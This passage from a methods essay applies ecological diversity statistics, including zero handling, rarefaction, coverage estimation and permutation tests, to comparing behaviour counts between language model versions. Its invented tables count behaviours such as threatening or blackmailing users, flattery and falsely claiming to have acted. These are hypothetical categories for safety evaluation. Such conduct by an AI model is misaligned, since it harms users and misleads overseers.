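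In another case, joint absences were misleading. PRIMER-e's *Comparison of resemblance measures*, part of the manual for an ecological software package, describes a line of 12 sites across a sewage-sludge dumping ground in Scotland's Firth of Clyde. Only three species lived at the centre, and these were almost absent from the ends. Euclidean distance still placed the centre close to the ends, partly because both lacked many of the species that thrived in moderate pollution. The centre was too polluted for those species, and the ends were not enriched enough to attract them.

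The two cases differ in whether the observer knows why the species are missing. An evaluator of language models can often test why a behaviour is missing. If each version is given 1,000 prompts designed to provoke it into threatening the user and neither ever does, the two zeros are good evidence about both versions. The Jaccard and Bray–Curtis indices would discard that evidence, although it may be the most important result of a safety evaluation.

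### Three kinds of zero

What we can conclude from a zero count depends on how it arose. *What does a zero mean?* (Blasco-Moreno, Pérez-Casany and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes false zeros, caused by mistakes in design or observation, random zeros, caused by chance in sampling, and structural zeros, caused by limits in the biological system. In the paper's example, an insect may be missing from a plant because someone looked at the wrong time of year, because there were too few insects to reach every plant, or because the insect doesn't eat that plant.

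An evaluation of a language model has close equivalents:

- The evaluator never provoked the behaviour. A prompt set without any mention of self-harm can't show whether a model would encourage it. A labeller that overlooks a behaviour also produces a false zero.
- The evaluator tried to provoke the behaviour but didn't see it in this sample. Either the version never does it, or it does so too rarely for the sample to include a case.
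- The setting rules the behaviour out. A chatbot without access to files can't delete one.

Blasco-Moreno and colleagues warn that the difference between a false zero and a structural zero can be subtle and depends on the question. For example, a chatbot tested without file access will show zero deleted files. This zero is structural if the question is how the chatbot behaves without file access, but it is false if the company plans to connect the same model to users' files, because the test took place in the wrong setting.

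### How common could an unseen behaviour be?

If the evaluator did try to provoke a behaviour, the number of replies limits how common it can be. A behaviour with a true rate of p is missing from n independent replies with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a behaviour appears in none of 1,000 replies, the upper bound on its rate is about 0.3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the formula 3/n to surgeons who have not seen a certain complication, if they have more than 30 cases. A statistics note from the University of York uses a tail probability of 2.5% instead of 5%, as is usual for a two-sided interval, which raises the bound to 0.37%.

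The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test, and n should include only replies to prompts that could provoke the behaviour. If 50 of the 1,000 replies answer such prompts, the bound is about 6%. The replies must also be independent. With five replies to each of 200 prompts, the bound could be as high as 1.5%, because all five replies to each prompt might show the same behaviour, leaving only 200 independent replies.

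Each bound has its own 5% risk of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low grows with the length of the checklist. To be 95% confident in all the bounds on a list of 100 behaviours at once, the evaluator can allow each a risk of only 0.05%. This raises the bound for 1,000 replies from 0.3% to 0.76%.

Even a well-tested double zero doesn't prove that nothing changed. If an update raised the rate of a behaviour from 1 in 100,000 replies to 1 in 500, the behaviour would be absent from samples of 1,000 replies from each version about 13% of the time. A product with a million conversations a day would go from about 10 cases a day to 2,000.

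The most useful rule is to leave double zeros out of the index and report tested absences separately, each with its bound. The index then describes the behaviours that occurred, and a long list of absences can't dilute it. An invented report might look like this, assuming independent replies:

| Behaviour that neither version showed | Relevant replies per version | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals a password | 1,000 | Tested; below 0.3% in each version |
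| Blackmails the user | 50 | Tested; below 6% in each version |
| Encourages self-harm | 0 | Not tested |
| Deletes a file | Not applicable | Impossible without file access |

Behaviours missing from the checklist need a different kind of estimate, which uses the number of categories that appeared only once or twice.

### Prompts with almost no counts

Leaving out double zeros causes trouble if hardly anything else remains. This can happen when an evaluator compares the versions prompt by prompt and counts only misbehaviour. Many prompts will then have one case or none, and Bray–Curtis becomes, in the words of Clarke, Somerfield and Chapman (2006), in *On resemblance measures for ecological studies*, "erratic (or even undefined)". They propose a zero-adjusted version, which adds 2 to the denominator:

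BC₀ = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ| / (2 + Σ (xᵢ + yᵢ))

This is the same as adding an imaginary species with one individual at every site. The table shows the effect on a single prompt.

| Old version | New version | Bray–Curtis | Zero-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threat | One threat | 0 | 0 |
| One threat | One invented source | 2/2 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| One threat | No misbehaviour | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
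| No misbehaviour | No misbehaviour | 0/0, undefined | 0/2 = 0 |

With larger counts the adjustment hardly matters. For the full running example it changes 256/2,000 to 256/2,002, still 0.128. On the bleached reef it mattered a great deal, because five of the ten lines in 1983 had at most two species. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation), PRIMER-e reports that ordinary Bray–Curtis separated 1981 from 1983 at 0.43 and the adjusted version at 0.87.

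The 2 in the formula is meant for counts. With shares, it would halve the running example's index from 0.128 to 0.064. For data other than counts, PRIMER-e's *Zero-adjusted Bray-Curtis* recommends giving the imaginary species the smallest non-zero value likely to occur, which would be 0.001 for shares of 1,000 replies.

The same manual advises against the adjustment if samples from very different places could be empty simply because they were small. It recommends removing the empty samples and using ordinary Bray–Curtis instead. Five replies per prompt is a small sample and usually won't include a behaviour that occurs in 5% of replies, so two empty rows are weak evidence that the versions behave alike.

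However, removing empty rows can exaggerate the change. Suppose that 190 of 200 prompts have no misbehaviour in either version, and that each of the other 10 has one threat from the old version and none from the new one. The average Bray–Curtis value is 1 without the empty rows, while the average zero-adjusted value over all 200 prompts is 0.017. An evaluator who removes rows should report how many. Keeping ordinary compliance in the table is usually simpler, because every reply is then counted and no row is empty.

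### Squared distances between shares

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking whether a company that sells access to a model really runs the model it advertises. The method uses squared Euclidean distance, so the ecologists' objection might seem to apply. The researchers give the advertised model and the one the company runs 20 tasks, each with several tools that would do the job equally well, such as three calendar tools with different names. They collect 50 replies per task, calculate how often each model chooses each tool, and add up the squared differences. The method told apart all 630 pairs among 36 models and raised no false alarms when comparing a model with itself.

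Every task has a fixed list of outcomes, typically four to six, including "no tool call" and "malformed call". A tool that neither model chooses adds (0 − 0)² = 0 to the sum and leaves the other shares unchanged, so padding the list with unused tools has no effect. Using shares also removes the problem of small totals. In the three-site example, the Euclidean distance between shares is 0.24 for sites 1 and 2 and 1.22 for sites 2 and 3, which ranks the two pairs correctly.

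Legendre and De Cáceres found that Euclidean distance between shares treats double zeros correctly but isn't always highest for sites that share no species. Suppose one model divides its choices equally among three tools and another divides them equally among three others. The squared distance is 6 × (1/3)² = 0.67. If a model that always chose one tool switches to another in 60% of its replies, the squared distance is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The partial change therefore scores higher than the complete replacement, whereas Bray–Curtis gives 0.6 for the partial change and 1 for the complete replacement.

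This hardly matters for AgentProv's main purpose, deciding whether two models differ at all, because the distance between the true shares is zero only if the shares are identical. It matters more when someone uses the distance to judge how much the models differ, as Wang and colleagues do when they report that models from the same family are usually closer together than models from different families.

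The choice of tasks can also pad the comparison. AgentProv divides each count by the total number of replies to all tasks, so adding 20 tasks on which the models behave identically to an original 20 would halve every difference and cut the squared distance to a quarter. The threshold for deciding that two models differ would also fall, because the method recalculates it from the same tasks, but a distance measured on 20 tasks would not be comparable with one measured on 40.

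## Correcting for unequal samples and unseen behaviours

Whether a rare behaviour appears in a table of counts depends partly on luck. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.1% is absent from about 37% of samples of 1,000 replies. If an evaluator draws two such samples from the same version, the chance that only one contains the behaviour is 2 × 0.37 × 0.63, or about 47%.

### A version compared with itself

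Suppose a version has 5 common behaviours and 20 rare ones, each with a rate of 0.1%. Two samples of 1,000 replies from this version will share the 5 common behaviours and, on average, 8 of the rare ones. On average, another 9.3 rare behaviours will appear in only one of the samples. The Jaccard dissimilarity is therefore about 9.3/(13 + 9.3), or 0.42, although the model's behaviour has not changed. The dissimilarity between the two versions in the running example is only 0.375.

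| Replies in each sample | Chance of missing a given rare behaviour | Jaccard between two samples of one version |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 82% | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.42 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.08 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 0.01 |

Unequal samples add a second error. If the evaluator has 1,000 replies from the old version and 5,000 from a new version that behaves identically, about seven rare behaviours will appear only in the new version's sample, so the update will seem to have introduced them. Almost no behaviours will appear only in the old version's sample.

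Ecologists have the same problem. McGlinn, Blowes and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling non-random structure from random placement when estimating β-diversity*, give the example of catching 40 animals in a region with 50 species. The catch must miss at least 10 species, and a second catch will miss a different set, so the two will differ even if the animals come from the same community. McGlinn and colleagues warn that this affects every measure of beta diversity that ignores sampling, including those that use abundances. Missing rare species affects these abundance measures less, but chance alone still raises them above zero.

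### Reducing samples to the same size

Howard Sanders developed rarefaction in 1968 to compare the number of species in marine samples of different sizes, according to *Review and revamp of compositional data transformation*. The method estimates how many species the larger sample would have contained if it had been as small as the other one. An ecologist can draw many random subsamples of the smaller size from the larger sample and average their species counts.

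For the number of categories, a formula gives the average directly. If a sample has N replies, of which Nᵢ belong to category i, the expected number of categories in a random subsample of m replies is

E[S_m] = Σ [1 − C(N − Nᵢ, m) / C(N, m)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that none of the m replies in the subsample belongs to category i, so each term of the sum is the probability that at least one does. The table applies the formula to the running example, reducing each version from 1,000 replies to 200.

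| Behaviour category | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Complies with a caveat | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Refuses | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Asks a question | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flatters | 0.83 | 0 |
| Invents a source | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Threatens the user | 0 | 0.59 |
| Falsely claims to have acted | 0 | 0.20 |
| Expected number of categories | 5.19 | 5.46 |

The full samples contain 6 and 7 behaviours, a difference of 1. Subsampling narrows this difference to about 0.3. It also lowers the Jaccard dissimilarity from 0.375 for the full samples to an average of 0.33 for the subsamples.

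Rarefaction stops a larger sample from looking richer just because it is larger. It doesn't remove the error in the self-comparison, where both samples had 1,000 replies and Jaccard was still 0.42.

### Coverage

Two samples of the same size can also differ in how well they represent their versions. Suppose one version has 10 equally common behaviours and another has 20. Ten replies from each will show 6.5 and 8.0 behaviours on average, so the second version will seem only 23% richer, although it has twice as many behaviours.

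The behaviours in those ten replies account for 65% of everything the first version does, but only 40% of what the second does. Ecologists call this percentage the sample's coverage. The second version needs about 20 replies to reach 65% coverage, and will then have shown 13 behaviours on average, twice as many as the first showed in ten. In this case, comparing the versions at equal coverage gives the right ratio, unlike comparing them at the same number of replies.

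Coverage depends on the probabilities of behaviours that nobody has seen, so an evaluator has to estimate it. The standard method is named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. It uses the singletons, the categories that occur exactly once. If there are f₁ singletons in a sample of n replies, a reply picked at random has probability f₁/n of being the only one in its category. Its category would then be new to someone who had seen only the other replies, so f₁/n estimates the probability that the next reply will show something new.

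*Forking* (2026) gives the exact relationship. Category i occurs exactly once in n + 1 replies with probability (n + 1)pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all categories and dividing by n + 1 gives

E[f₁ in n + 1 replies] / (n + 1) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The right side is the probability that the next reply belongs to a category missing from the first n replies, averaged over all possible samples. The simpler ratio f₁/n therefore estimates this probability for a sample of n − 1 replies. The difference matters only when n is tiny; after a single reply, for example, f₁/n is always 1.

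*Forking* also tests the idea on ordinary text. It counts which tokens follow each context in about 50 million tokens, then measures how often a token new to that context follows it in another 49 million. An estimate that pools many contexts closely tracked how the rate of new tokens varied with a context's frequency, but was too low overall.

Anne Chao and Lou Jost refined the estimate by adding the number of doubletons, f₂, which are categories that occur exactly twice:

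coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

In the running example, the old version has no singletons, so its estimated coverage is 100%. The new version has one singleton, the false claim to have acted, and no doubletons, so its estimated coverage is 99.9%. Neither figure is precise. The old version could still have an unseen behaviour with a rate of up to about 0.3%, by the upper bound for zero cases. The new version's figure would rise to 100% if its one singleton turned out to be mislabelled.

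Coverage can make a much larger difference where many categories are rare. *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation* (Chao and Jost, 2012) uses beetle counts from two forest sites at Osa in Costa Rica.

| | Second-growth forest | Old-growth forest |
|---|---|---|
| Beetles | 976 | 237 |
| Species | 140 | 112 |
| Singletons | 70 | 84 |
| Doubletons | 17 | 10 |
| Estimated coverage | 93% | 65% |

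The second-growth sample contains more species than the old-growth sample, 140 to 112, but a random subsample of 237 of its beetles would contain only about 70. At that equal sample size, the old-growth forest is 1.6 times as rich. At an equal coverage of 65%, the second-growth sample shrinks to about 56 beetles and about 31 species, which makes the old-growth forest 3.6 times as rich.

### How many behaviours are missing?

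Coverage estimates how often unseen behaviours occur, not how many there are. A hundred unseen behaviours that each occur once in 100,000 replies lower coverage by the same 0.1% as one that occurs once in 1,000. The Chao1 estimator gives a lower bound on the total number of categories, from the number observed, S:

Chao1 = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

In the self-comparison example, a sample of 1,000 replies contains on average 17.6 of the 25 behaviours, including 7.4 singletons and 3.7 doubletons. Chao1 adds 7.4² / (2 × 3.7) = 7.4 unseen behaviours, which gives the correct total of 25. The estimate is accurate because the 20 rare behaviours are equally rare. If half of them were a thousand times rarer, they would add almost no singletons or doubletons, and Chao1 would miss most of them.

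The formula fails if there are no doubletons, so researchers often add f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)) instead. In the running example, this adds nothing to the estimated number of behaviours for either version, although the new version's single false claim does lower its estimated coverage.

An evaluator may be more interested in what another batch of replies would reveal. The naturalist Alexander Corbet had a similar question after trapping butterflies in British Malaya for two years. As Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, recounts, Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip might find. With fₖ for the number of categories seen k times, the Good–Toulmin estimator predicts that a further sample r times as large as the first will add

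r f₁ − r² f₂ + r³ f₃ − r⁴ f₄ + …

new categories. Eriksson proves that this estimator has good properties if the second sample is no larger than the first, but its error grows quickly beyond that. For 500 more replies from the new version in the running example, r is 0.5 and the formula predicts about 0.5 new behaviours. For the old version it predicts −0.25, which is impossible. With only six categories and no singletons, there is too little information for a useful forecast.

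Software testers can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop if they treat testing as species discovery, as Böhme does. If a million inputs have produced 50 behaviours that occurred only once, the chance that the next input reveals a new behaviour is about 50 in a million. The chance that it triggers a new kind of crash should be no higher, because such a crash would be a new behaviour. An evaluator could make the same argument about a language model's next reply, provided that future prompts resemble those in the test and the labeller would recognise a new behaviour.

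These estimators also assume that the replies are independent. Eriksson points out that a butterfly collector tends to catch several of the same species on one day, so it is more realistic to treat the days as independent than the individual butterflies. Five replies to the same prompt are like five butterflies caught on the same day. If a strange prompt produces the same rare behaviour twice, that behaviour is no longer a singleton, and coverage will seem higher than it is. Counting the prompts on which a behaviour occurs, instead of the replies, avoids this.

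### Overlap between incomplete samples

An index can also allow for behaviours that both versions have but only one sample shows. The best-known example is the Chao–Jaccard index, which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2005. Let U be the share of the old version's replies that belong to behaviours found in both samples, and V the same share for the new version. The dissimilarity is

Chao–Jaccard = 1 − UV / (U + V − UV)

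The method then raises U to include shared behaviours that the new version's sample missed:

U = Σ xᵢ/n + [(m − 1)/m] × [g₁/(2g₂)] × Σ′ xᵢ/n

Here xᵢ is the number of the old version's replies in category i, and n and m are the sizes of the old and new samples. The first sum includes every behaviour found in both samples, and the second includes only those that occur exactly once in the new sample. Of the shared behaviours, g₁ occur once in the new sample and g₂ occur twice. Like Chao1, the correction uses behaviours that barely appear in the new sample to estimate how much that sample missed. The formula for V is the same with the two versions exchanged.

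If the counts in the self-comparison example equal their expected values, U and V are both 0.993 before the correction and 1 after it. The dissimilarity falls from 0.015 to the correct value of 0, whereas ordinary Jaccard is 0.42.

In the running example, U is 0.992 and V is 0.995, and the correction adds nothing because no shared behaviour is a singleton. The Chao–Jaccard dissimilarity is 0.013, compared with 0.375 for ordinary Jaccard. The drawback is that, despite its name, the index weights behaviours by how often they occur, so the four threats hardly affect it.

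McGlinn and colleagues also correct beta diversity calculated from Hill numbers. They compare alpha and gamma diversity for the same number of individuals, chosen to reach a target coverage. Two identical versions would then have a beta of 1 on average, so the method is useful for detecting change beyond chance.

However, this beta can be too low when the versions are very different. Suppose each version has 10 equally common behaviours and they share none, so the pooled replies have 20. For ten replies, alpha is 6.5 and gamma is 8.0, as in the earlier example of 10 and 20 behaviours. Beta is therefore 1.23, although it should be 2 when two versions share no behaviours.

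In 2023 Chao and colleagues published a method that calculates alpha and gamma at the same coverage instead. At 65% coverage, alpha in this example is 6.5 and gamma is 13, so beta is 2. The guide to their software, *An Introduction to iNEXT.beta3D via Examples*, describes beta diversity standardised by sample size as "not a statistically valid measure", and the program doesn't calculate it.

The guide also warns that data with only a few species may contain too little information for the program. The running example, with eight behaviours and one singleton, is such a case. The method is better suited to surveys with hundreds of detailed categories. Where trees of the same species grow in clusters, the guide recommends counting the subplots that contain each species instead of individual trees. Counting the prompts that produce each behaviour, instead of individual replies, follows the same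 principle.

### Coverage in a study of language models

Wright and colleagues used coverage in their study of the claims that 27 systems make. They argue that giving every system the same number of prompts is not enough. A sample may contain almost all of a repetitive system's claims about a topic but miss many of a more varied system's rare claims. Equal sampling therefore makes the two systems look more similar than they are.

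The researchers grouped claims that implied each other, then used Chao and Jost's formula to estimate each system's coverage of each topic. They then randomly reduced each set of claims to the lowest coverage that any system had reached, and calculated the Hill number of order 1, or effective number of claims.

GPT-5 had the highest average of all the systems, at 2,621 effective claims per topic. The baseline, up to 40 web pages from a Google search for each topic, averaged 3,110. The true gap is probably larger, because the web pages usually had lower coverage than the systems and the researchers didn't reduce the systems' samples to match that coverage. Giving systems retrieved web pages raised their diversity by about 660 effective claims, from a base of about 940. Large models were less diverse than small ones.

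Grouping errors can distort the coverage estimates by creating false singletons. In a check by a judge model, about 14% of claims left outside a group should have been in it. If 30% of a system's claims seem to be singletons but 14% of those are false, the true share is about 26%, so coverage is 74% instead of 70%. The comparison is fair only if such errors are about equally common for every system.

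The estimator also doesn't account for the dependence between claims in the same reply. Each reply contains about 40 claims on average, and because a reply is unlikely to keep repeating one point, its claims are more varied than the same number of claims from separate replies would be.

An evaluator could find out how many of GPT-4o's claims GPT-5 kept by applying Chao and colleagues' coverage-based beta to the same groups of claims.

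### Fine categories never run out

Estimates of unseen behaviour depend heavily on how the evaluator defines a category. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* with short prompt instructions, such as "no filler words". To estimate how many useful instructions a search had not yet found, they collected 180 instructions in three batches for each of five tasks and treated each group of similarly worded instructions as a species.

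When two instructions had to share at least half of their words to count as the same species, nearly every instruction was its own species, and the estimated chance that the next one would be new stayed near 100%. When sharing a quarter was enough, the same instructions gave finite Chao1 estimates of the total number of species, from about 191 for one task to about 550 for another. Spangher and colleagues conclude that whether the search seems complete depends on how finely they divide the instructions, not on the task.

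Chao1 was also unstable. For one task the estimate was 337, but leaving out one of the three batches changed it to anywhere from 159 to 498. It rose to 1,061 when a stronger model suggested the instructions. The estimates therefore describe only what a particular search could still find. Similarly, an evaluator who collects replies to a fixed set of prompts can estimate only the behaviours that those prompts might still provoke.

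Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply a stricter standard of coverage to machine learning. They measure the share of cases in categories seen fewer than five times, which they consider too few for a system to handle those categories reliably. The share was about 95% in 275 hospital admissions classified by detailed diagnosis. In wearable-sensor data, it rose as they split 14 activities into 44 and then 78 categories.

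The method builds on Good–Turing, but Pal and colleagues calculated these results from observed frequencies alone, so their figures leave out categories that never occurred in the data. In the running example, the same calculation gives 0.2% for the old version and 0.5% for the new one, where threats (four cases) and false claims (one case) each fall below the threshold of five.

If an evaluator treats every wording as a separate behaviour, nearly every reply is a singleton and estimated coverage is close to zero. No correction can then make the comparison useful, so the evaluator has to use broader categories. With very broad categories, coverage quickly reaches 100%, but this shows only that replies fit the existing labels. A reply in the "other" category doesn't count as new, even if it is unlike any seen before.

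### The dispute over discarding data

Microbiologists have argued for more than a decade about whether rarefaction wastes data. They identify bacteria from DNA sequences, and the number of sequences per sample can vary a hundredfold for technical reasons. *Waste Not, Want Not* (McMurdie and Holmes, 2014) called reducing the larger samples "statistically inadmissible" because it discards valid data.

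McMurdie and Holmes imagine two samples, one with 100 sequences and one with 1,000, from communities that can contain only two species. A standard test detects that the species proportions differ between the samples. Cutting the larger sample to 100 sequences makes the variance of its estimated proportions ten times as large, and the test no longer detects the difference. They recommend statistical models that use all the data and account for sample size.

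McMurdie and Holmes also simulated 80 samples from two mixtures of ocean and gut bacteria and tested which methods could sort them into the right groups. Rarefying often did badly. In reply, *Waste not, want not* (Schloss, 2023) lists 11 problems with the test. The most important is that McMurdie and Holmes discarded the smallest 15% of samples before rarefying and then counted them as errors, so the method could never score above 85%. They also drew only one random subsample, whereas rarefaction traditionally averages over many. When Schloss kept all the samples and averaged over many subsamples, rarefaction did better than the alternatives.

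This confusion has practical consequences. *Facilitating bootstrapped and rarefaction-based microbiome diversity analysis with q2-boots* reports that most users of the popular program QIIME 2 consider its default workflow to be one that draws only one subsample. In the running example, a single subsample from the new version could contain all of its threats or none.

In *Rarefaction is currently the best approach to control for uneven sequencing effort*, Schloss (2024) then ran a broader simulation based on 12 sets of real samples. He shuffled the sequences in each set so that all samples came from the same community but kept their original sizes. Any relationship between dissimilarity and sample size was therefore an error. Jaccard and Bray–Curtis both depended on the difference in sample size, even when Schloss calculated Bray–Curtis from shares, and only rarefaction removed the effect.

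The test also compared two groups of samples from the same community, one with the smallest samples and the other with the largest. A statistical test at the 5% level should wrongly report a difference 5% of the time, and for beta diversity only rarefaction consistently kept to this rate. Schloss also rejects the criticism that rarefaction wastes data, because every sequence has a chance of being in each of the 100 or 1,000 subsamples.

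The newest simulations also largely favour rarefaction. In *Rarefaction is better than robust Aitchison PCA and other compositional data analysis*, Schloss (2026) found that a popular alternative had almost no power to detect small differences between communities. However, *metadeconfoundR*, a study of which individual species differ between groups, found that simple proportions limited the effect of sample size as effectively as rarefaction did.

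McMurdie and Holmes's objection is strongest for individual rates. An evaluator who wants to know whether refusals rose should use every reply. With a refusal rate of 15%, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points for 1,000 replies and 3.6 for 100, and averaging over subsamples does not make a test designed for 100 replies as sensitive as one that uses 1,000. Schloss's case is stronger for Jaccard or Bray–Curtis, because these indices change with sample size and repeated subsampling compares both versions at the same size.

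### Equal samples for language models

An evaluator can usually avoid the dispute by drawing the same number of replies to each prompt from both versions. In one part of Schloss's 2026 simulations, where all samples were the same size, most methods gave similar results. Generating a thousand more replies to even out the samples normally costs much less than another round of ecological fieldwork.

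Rarefaction is still useful if the developer has withdrawn the old version and only a few of its replies remain. Suppose the evaluator has 200 replies from the old version and the 1,000 from the new version in the running example. Reducing the new sample to 200 makes the indices comparable, but 41% of the subsamples will contain no threats. Averaging the index across subsamples gives the threats some influence on it, but a reader may still not know that they occurred. The evaluator should calculate the index from the reduced samples and list rare behaviours from the full ones.

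Coverage can help decide when to stop sampling. Chao and Jost note that if ecologists keep collecting until every sample reaches the same coverage, they don't have to throw any data away. However, the last few percentage points can require much more data. In Schloss's 2024 simulations, raising coverage from 90% to 95% took about three times as much data on average, and raising it to 99% took about 100 times as much.

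Even very high coverage can be too low for a safety evaluation. In the self-comparison example, 1,000 replies give 99.3% coverage, yet two samples of the same version have a Jaccard dissimilarity of 0.42. The new version in the running example has an estimated coverage of 99.9%. If that estimate is right, 1,000 of every million replies will show a kind of behaviour the evaluator has never seen.

Coverage also weights behaviours by how often they occur, not by how much harm they do. The missing 0.1% could be harmless jokes or instructions for making a weapon. Increasing the sample from 1,000 replies to 10,000 makes it almost certain to include a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of replies, but it will still miss one that occurs in 1 in 100,000 about 90% of the time. To find such rare behaviours, an evaluator will usually do better to use prompts designed to provoke them than to collect more replies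 to ordinary prompts.

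## Telling a real change from sampling noise

An abundance index such as Bray–Curtis is usually above zero even when both samples come from the same version, because chance makes the counts differ and the index adds up the absolute differences. For example, two samples of 1,000 replies from one version might contain 80 and 87 refusals. A positive index alone is therefore no evidence that an update changed anything. The evaluator needs to know how large the index gets when nothing has changed. This noise floor depends on the number of replies, the categories and the prompts, so no fixed threshold, such as 0.05, works for every comparison.

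### Estimating the noise floor

In a sample of n independent replies, the observed share of a category with true share pᵢ has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. The difference between two such samples has twice that variance. If the difference roughly follows a normal distribution, its average absolute size is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Adding this up over all categories and halving it gives the average Bray–Curtis value for two samples of the same version:

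expected BC ≈ Σ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / √(πn)

For the old version in the running example, the sum is

0.458 + 0.384 + 0.271 + 0.171 + 0.089 + 0.045 = 1.418

With 1,000 replies in each sample, the floor is 1.418/56.0, or 0.025. The same approach gives a rougher estimate of the value that only one comparison in 20 would exceed.

| Replies in each sample | Average index with no change | Exceeded by about 1 in 20 comparisons with no change |
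|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.146 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.015 |

The index between the old and new versions is 0.128, five times the floor for 1,000 replies, so chance is not a plausible explanation if the replies are independent. With 100 replies from each version, the same value would be weak evidence, because about one in ten comparisons of a version with itself would reach it.

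Finer categories raise the floor. If a version's replies fell equally into 50 categories, the sum would be 7 instead of 1.418, and two samples of 1,000 replies from that version would differ by 0.125 on average. An index of 0.128 would then suggest no change. Incidence indices can have an even higher floor, such as Jaccard's 0.42 in the earlier self-comparison.

Subtracting the floor would give a change of 0.103, which is too low because noise raises the index most when the true difference is near zero. For a large true difference, such as the rise in refusals from 80 to 150, chance is about as likely to lower the observed difference as to raise it. If the observed shares in the running example were the true ones, noise would raise the index by less than 0.001 on average.

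### Shuffling the version labels

The formula assumes independent replies, so measuring the noise floor directly is better. The evaluator can draw a second sample from the old version, using the same prompts, and calculate the index between the two old samples. This null comparison also includes variation that the formula leaves out, such as differences between servers. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove this variation. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that pairs of answers generated with the same weights and seeds began alike and then diverged.

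One null comparison gives only one value, but a permutation test gives thousands without any new replies. Suppose each version has answered a prompt five times. If the update changed nothing, any five of the ten replies could equally well have come from the old version. The evaluator therefore shuffles the version labels among these ten replies, does the same for every other prompt, and recalculates the index. After many repetitions,

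P = (1 + number of shuffles with an index at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 999 shuffles reaches the real index, P is 0.001.

Wang and colleagues used this method to compare models' choices of tools, with 1,000 shuffles within each task. They found no difference when they compared each of nine OpenAI models with itself, and a difference in all 36 pairs of distinct models. The calculation would be the same for successive versions of one model.

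The evaluator can shuffle version labels with any index, including an average of per-prompt values. Such an average detects changes that cancel out across prompts, but its floor, the value produced by sampling noise alone, is much higher. If a version complies with a prompt half the time and refuses it half the time, two samples of five replies from that version have an average Bray–Curtis value of 0.25. The permutation test allows for this because the values from shuffled labels are equally high.

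Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, apply a similar test to a single prompt without using categories. They compare how similar in meaning replies are within one sample with how similar they are between two samples. They shuffle the replies rather than the similarity scores because scores that share a reply are not independent. If the test finds no difference, they conclude only that the chosen similarity measure detected no shift in meaning. Similarly, a test based on behaviour categories can miss changes that the categories don't capture.

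A sensitive test can also detect differences that don't matter. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) proposes a broader definition of "no change" that includes the differences caused by rewording a question without changing its meaning. An evaluator could similarly measure how much the old version's behaviour shifts between rewordings and check whether the update shifted it more.

Whether a detected change is a false alarm also depends on how a version is defined. When Wang and colleagues added system prompts to models without changing their weights, a test based on the text of the replies reported a different model in 67% of cases, compared with 7% for their test of tool choices. These are false alarms for an auditor who wants to identify the weights, but if a version is defined by its system prompt as well as its weights, the text-based test may have found a real change.

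### Why replies to one prompt are not independent evidence

Shuffling within prompts shows whether behaviour changed on the tested prompts. Evaluators usually also want to know how much it would change on similar prompts outside the test. Five replies to one prompt provide less information about this than one reply to each of five prompts, because replies to the same prompt may all have the same cause.

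To allow for this, the evaluator can resample whole prompts. With 200 prompts, this means drawing 200 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn prompt keeps all its replies from both versions. The evaluator recalculates the result, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as an interval.

This works well for a change in the refusal rate, which can be positive or negative. For Bray–Curtis, the interval will almost always lie above zero even if nothing changed, because the index can't be negative and resampling adds noise. The evaluator should therefore use the permutation test to decide whether there was a change, and treat the interval as a rough guide to the size of the change.

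The right way to shuffle also depends on how the evaluator assigned prompts to versions. Manage, Accorsi and colleagues (2026), in *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA*, simulated studies of gut bacteria in which each person gave several samples. In one simulation, the condition varied within each person but was more common in some people than in others. The condition had no effect, yet shuffling labels freely among all samples produced a false alarm in 30% of trials. Shuffling only within each person reduced this to 4%. In another simulation, each person had the same condition throughout. Free shuffling gave false alarms in 74% of trials, compared with 5% when labels were shuffled between people so that all of a person's samples kept the same label.

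If the developer has withdrawn the old version and its surviving replies are to different prompts from the new version's, the evaluator has to shuffle whole prompts and assume that the two sets of prompts are comparable. If both versions answered every prompt equally often, shuffling replies freely across prompts gives some shuffled groups more replies to certain prompts than other groups get. This raises the noise floor and can hide a real change.

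### Trying several indices

An evaluator who tries several indices and reports the most striking one will too often mistake sampling noise for a real change, because the risk of a false alarm grows with each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so four tests at the 5% level would each need a P of at most 0.0125. This is stricter than necessary for indices calculated from the same table, because they tend to rise and fall together.

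A better method uses the same shuffles for every index. For each shuffle, the evaluator calculates the P value each index would have if that shuffle were the real data, and keeps the smallest. The smallest P value from the real data is evidence of a change only if few shuffles produce one as small. Alternatively, the evaluator can choose one main index in advance and describe the others as exploratory.

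### PERMANOVA and PERMDISP

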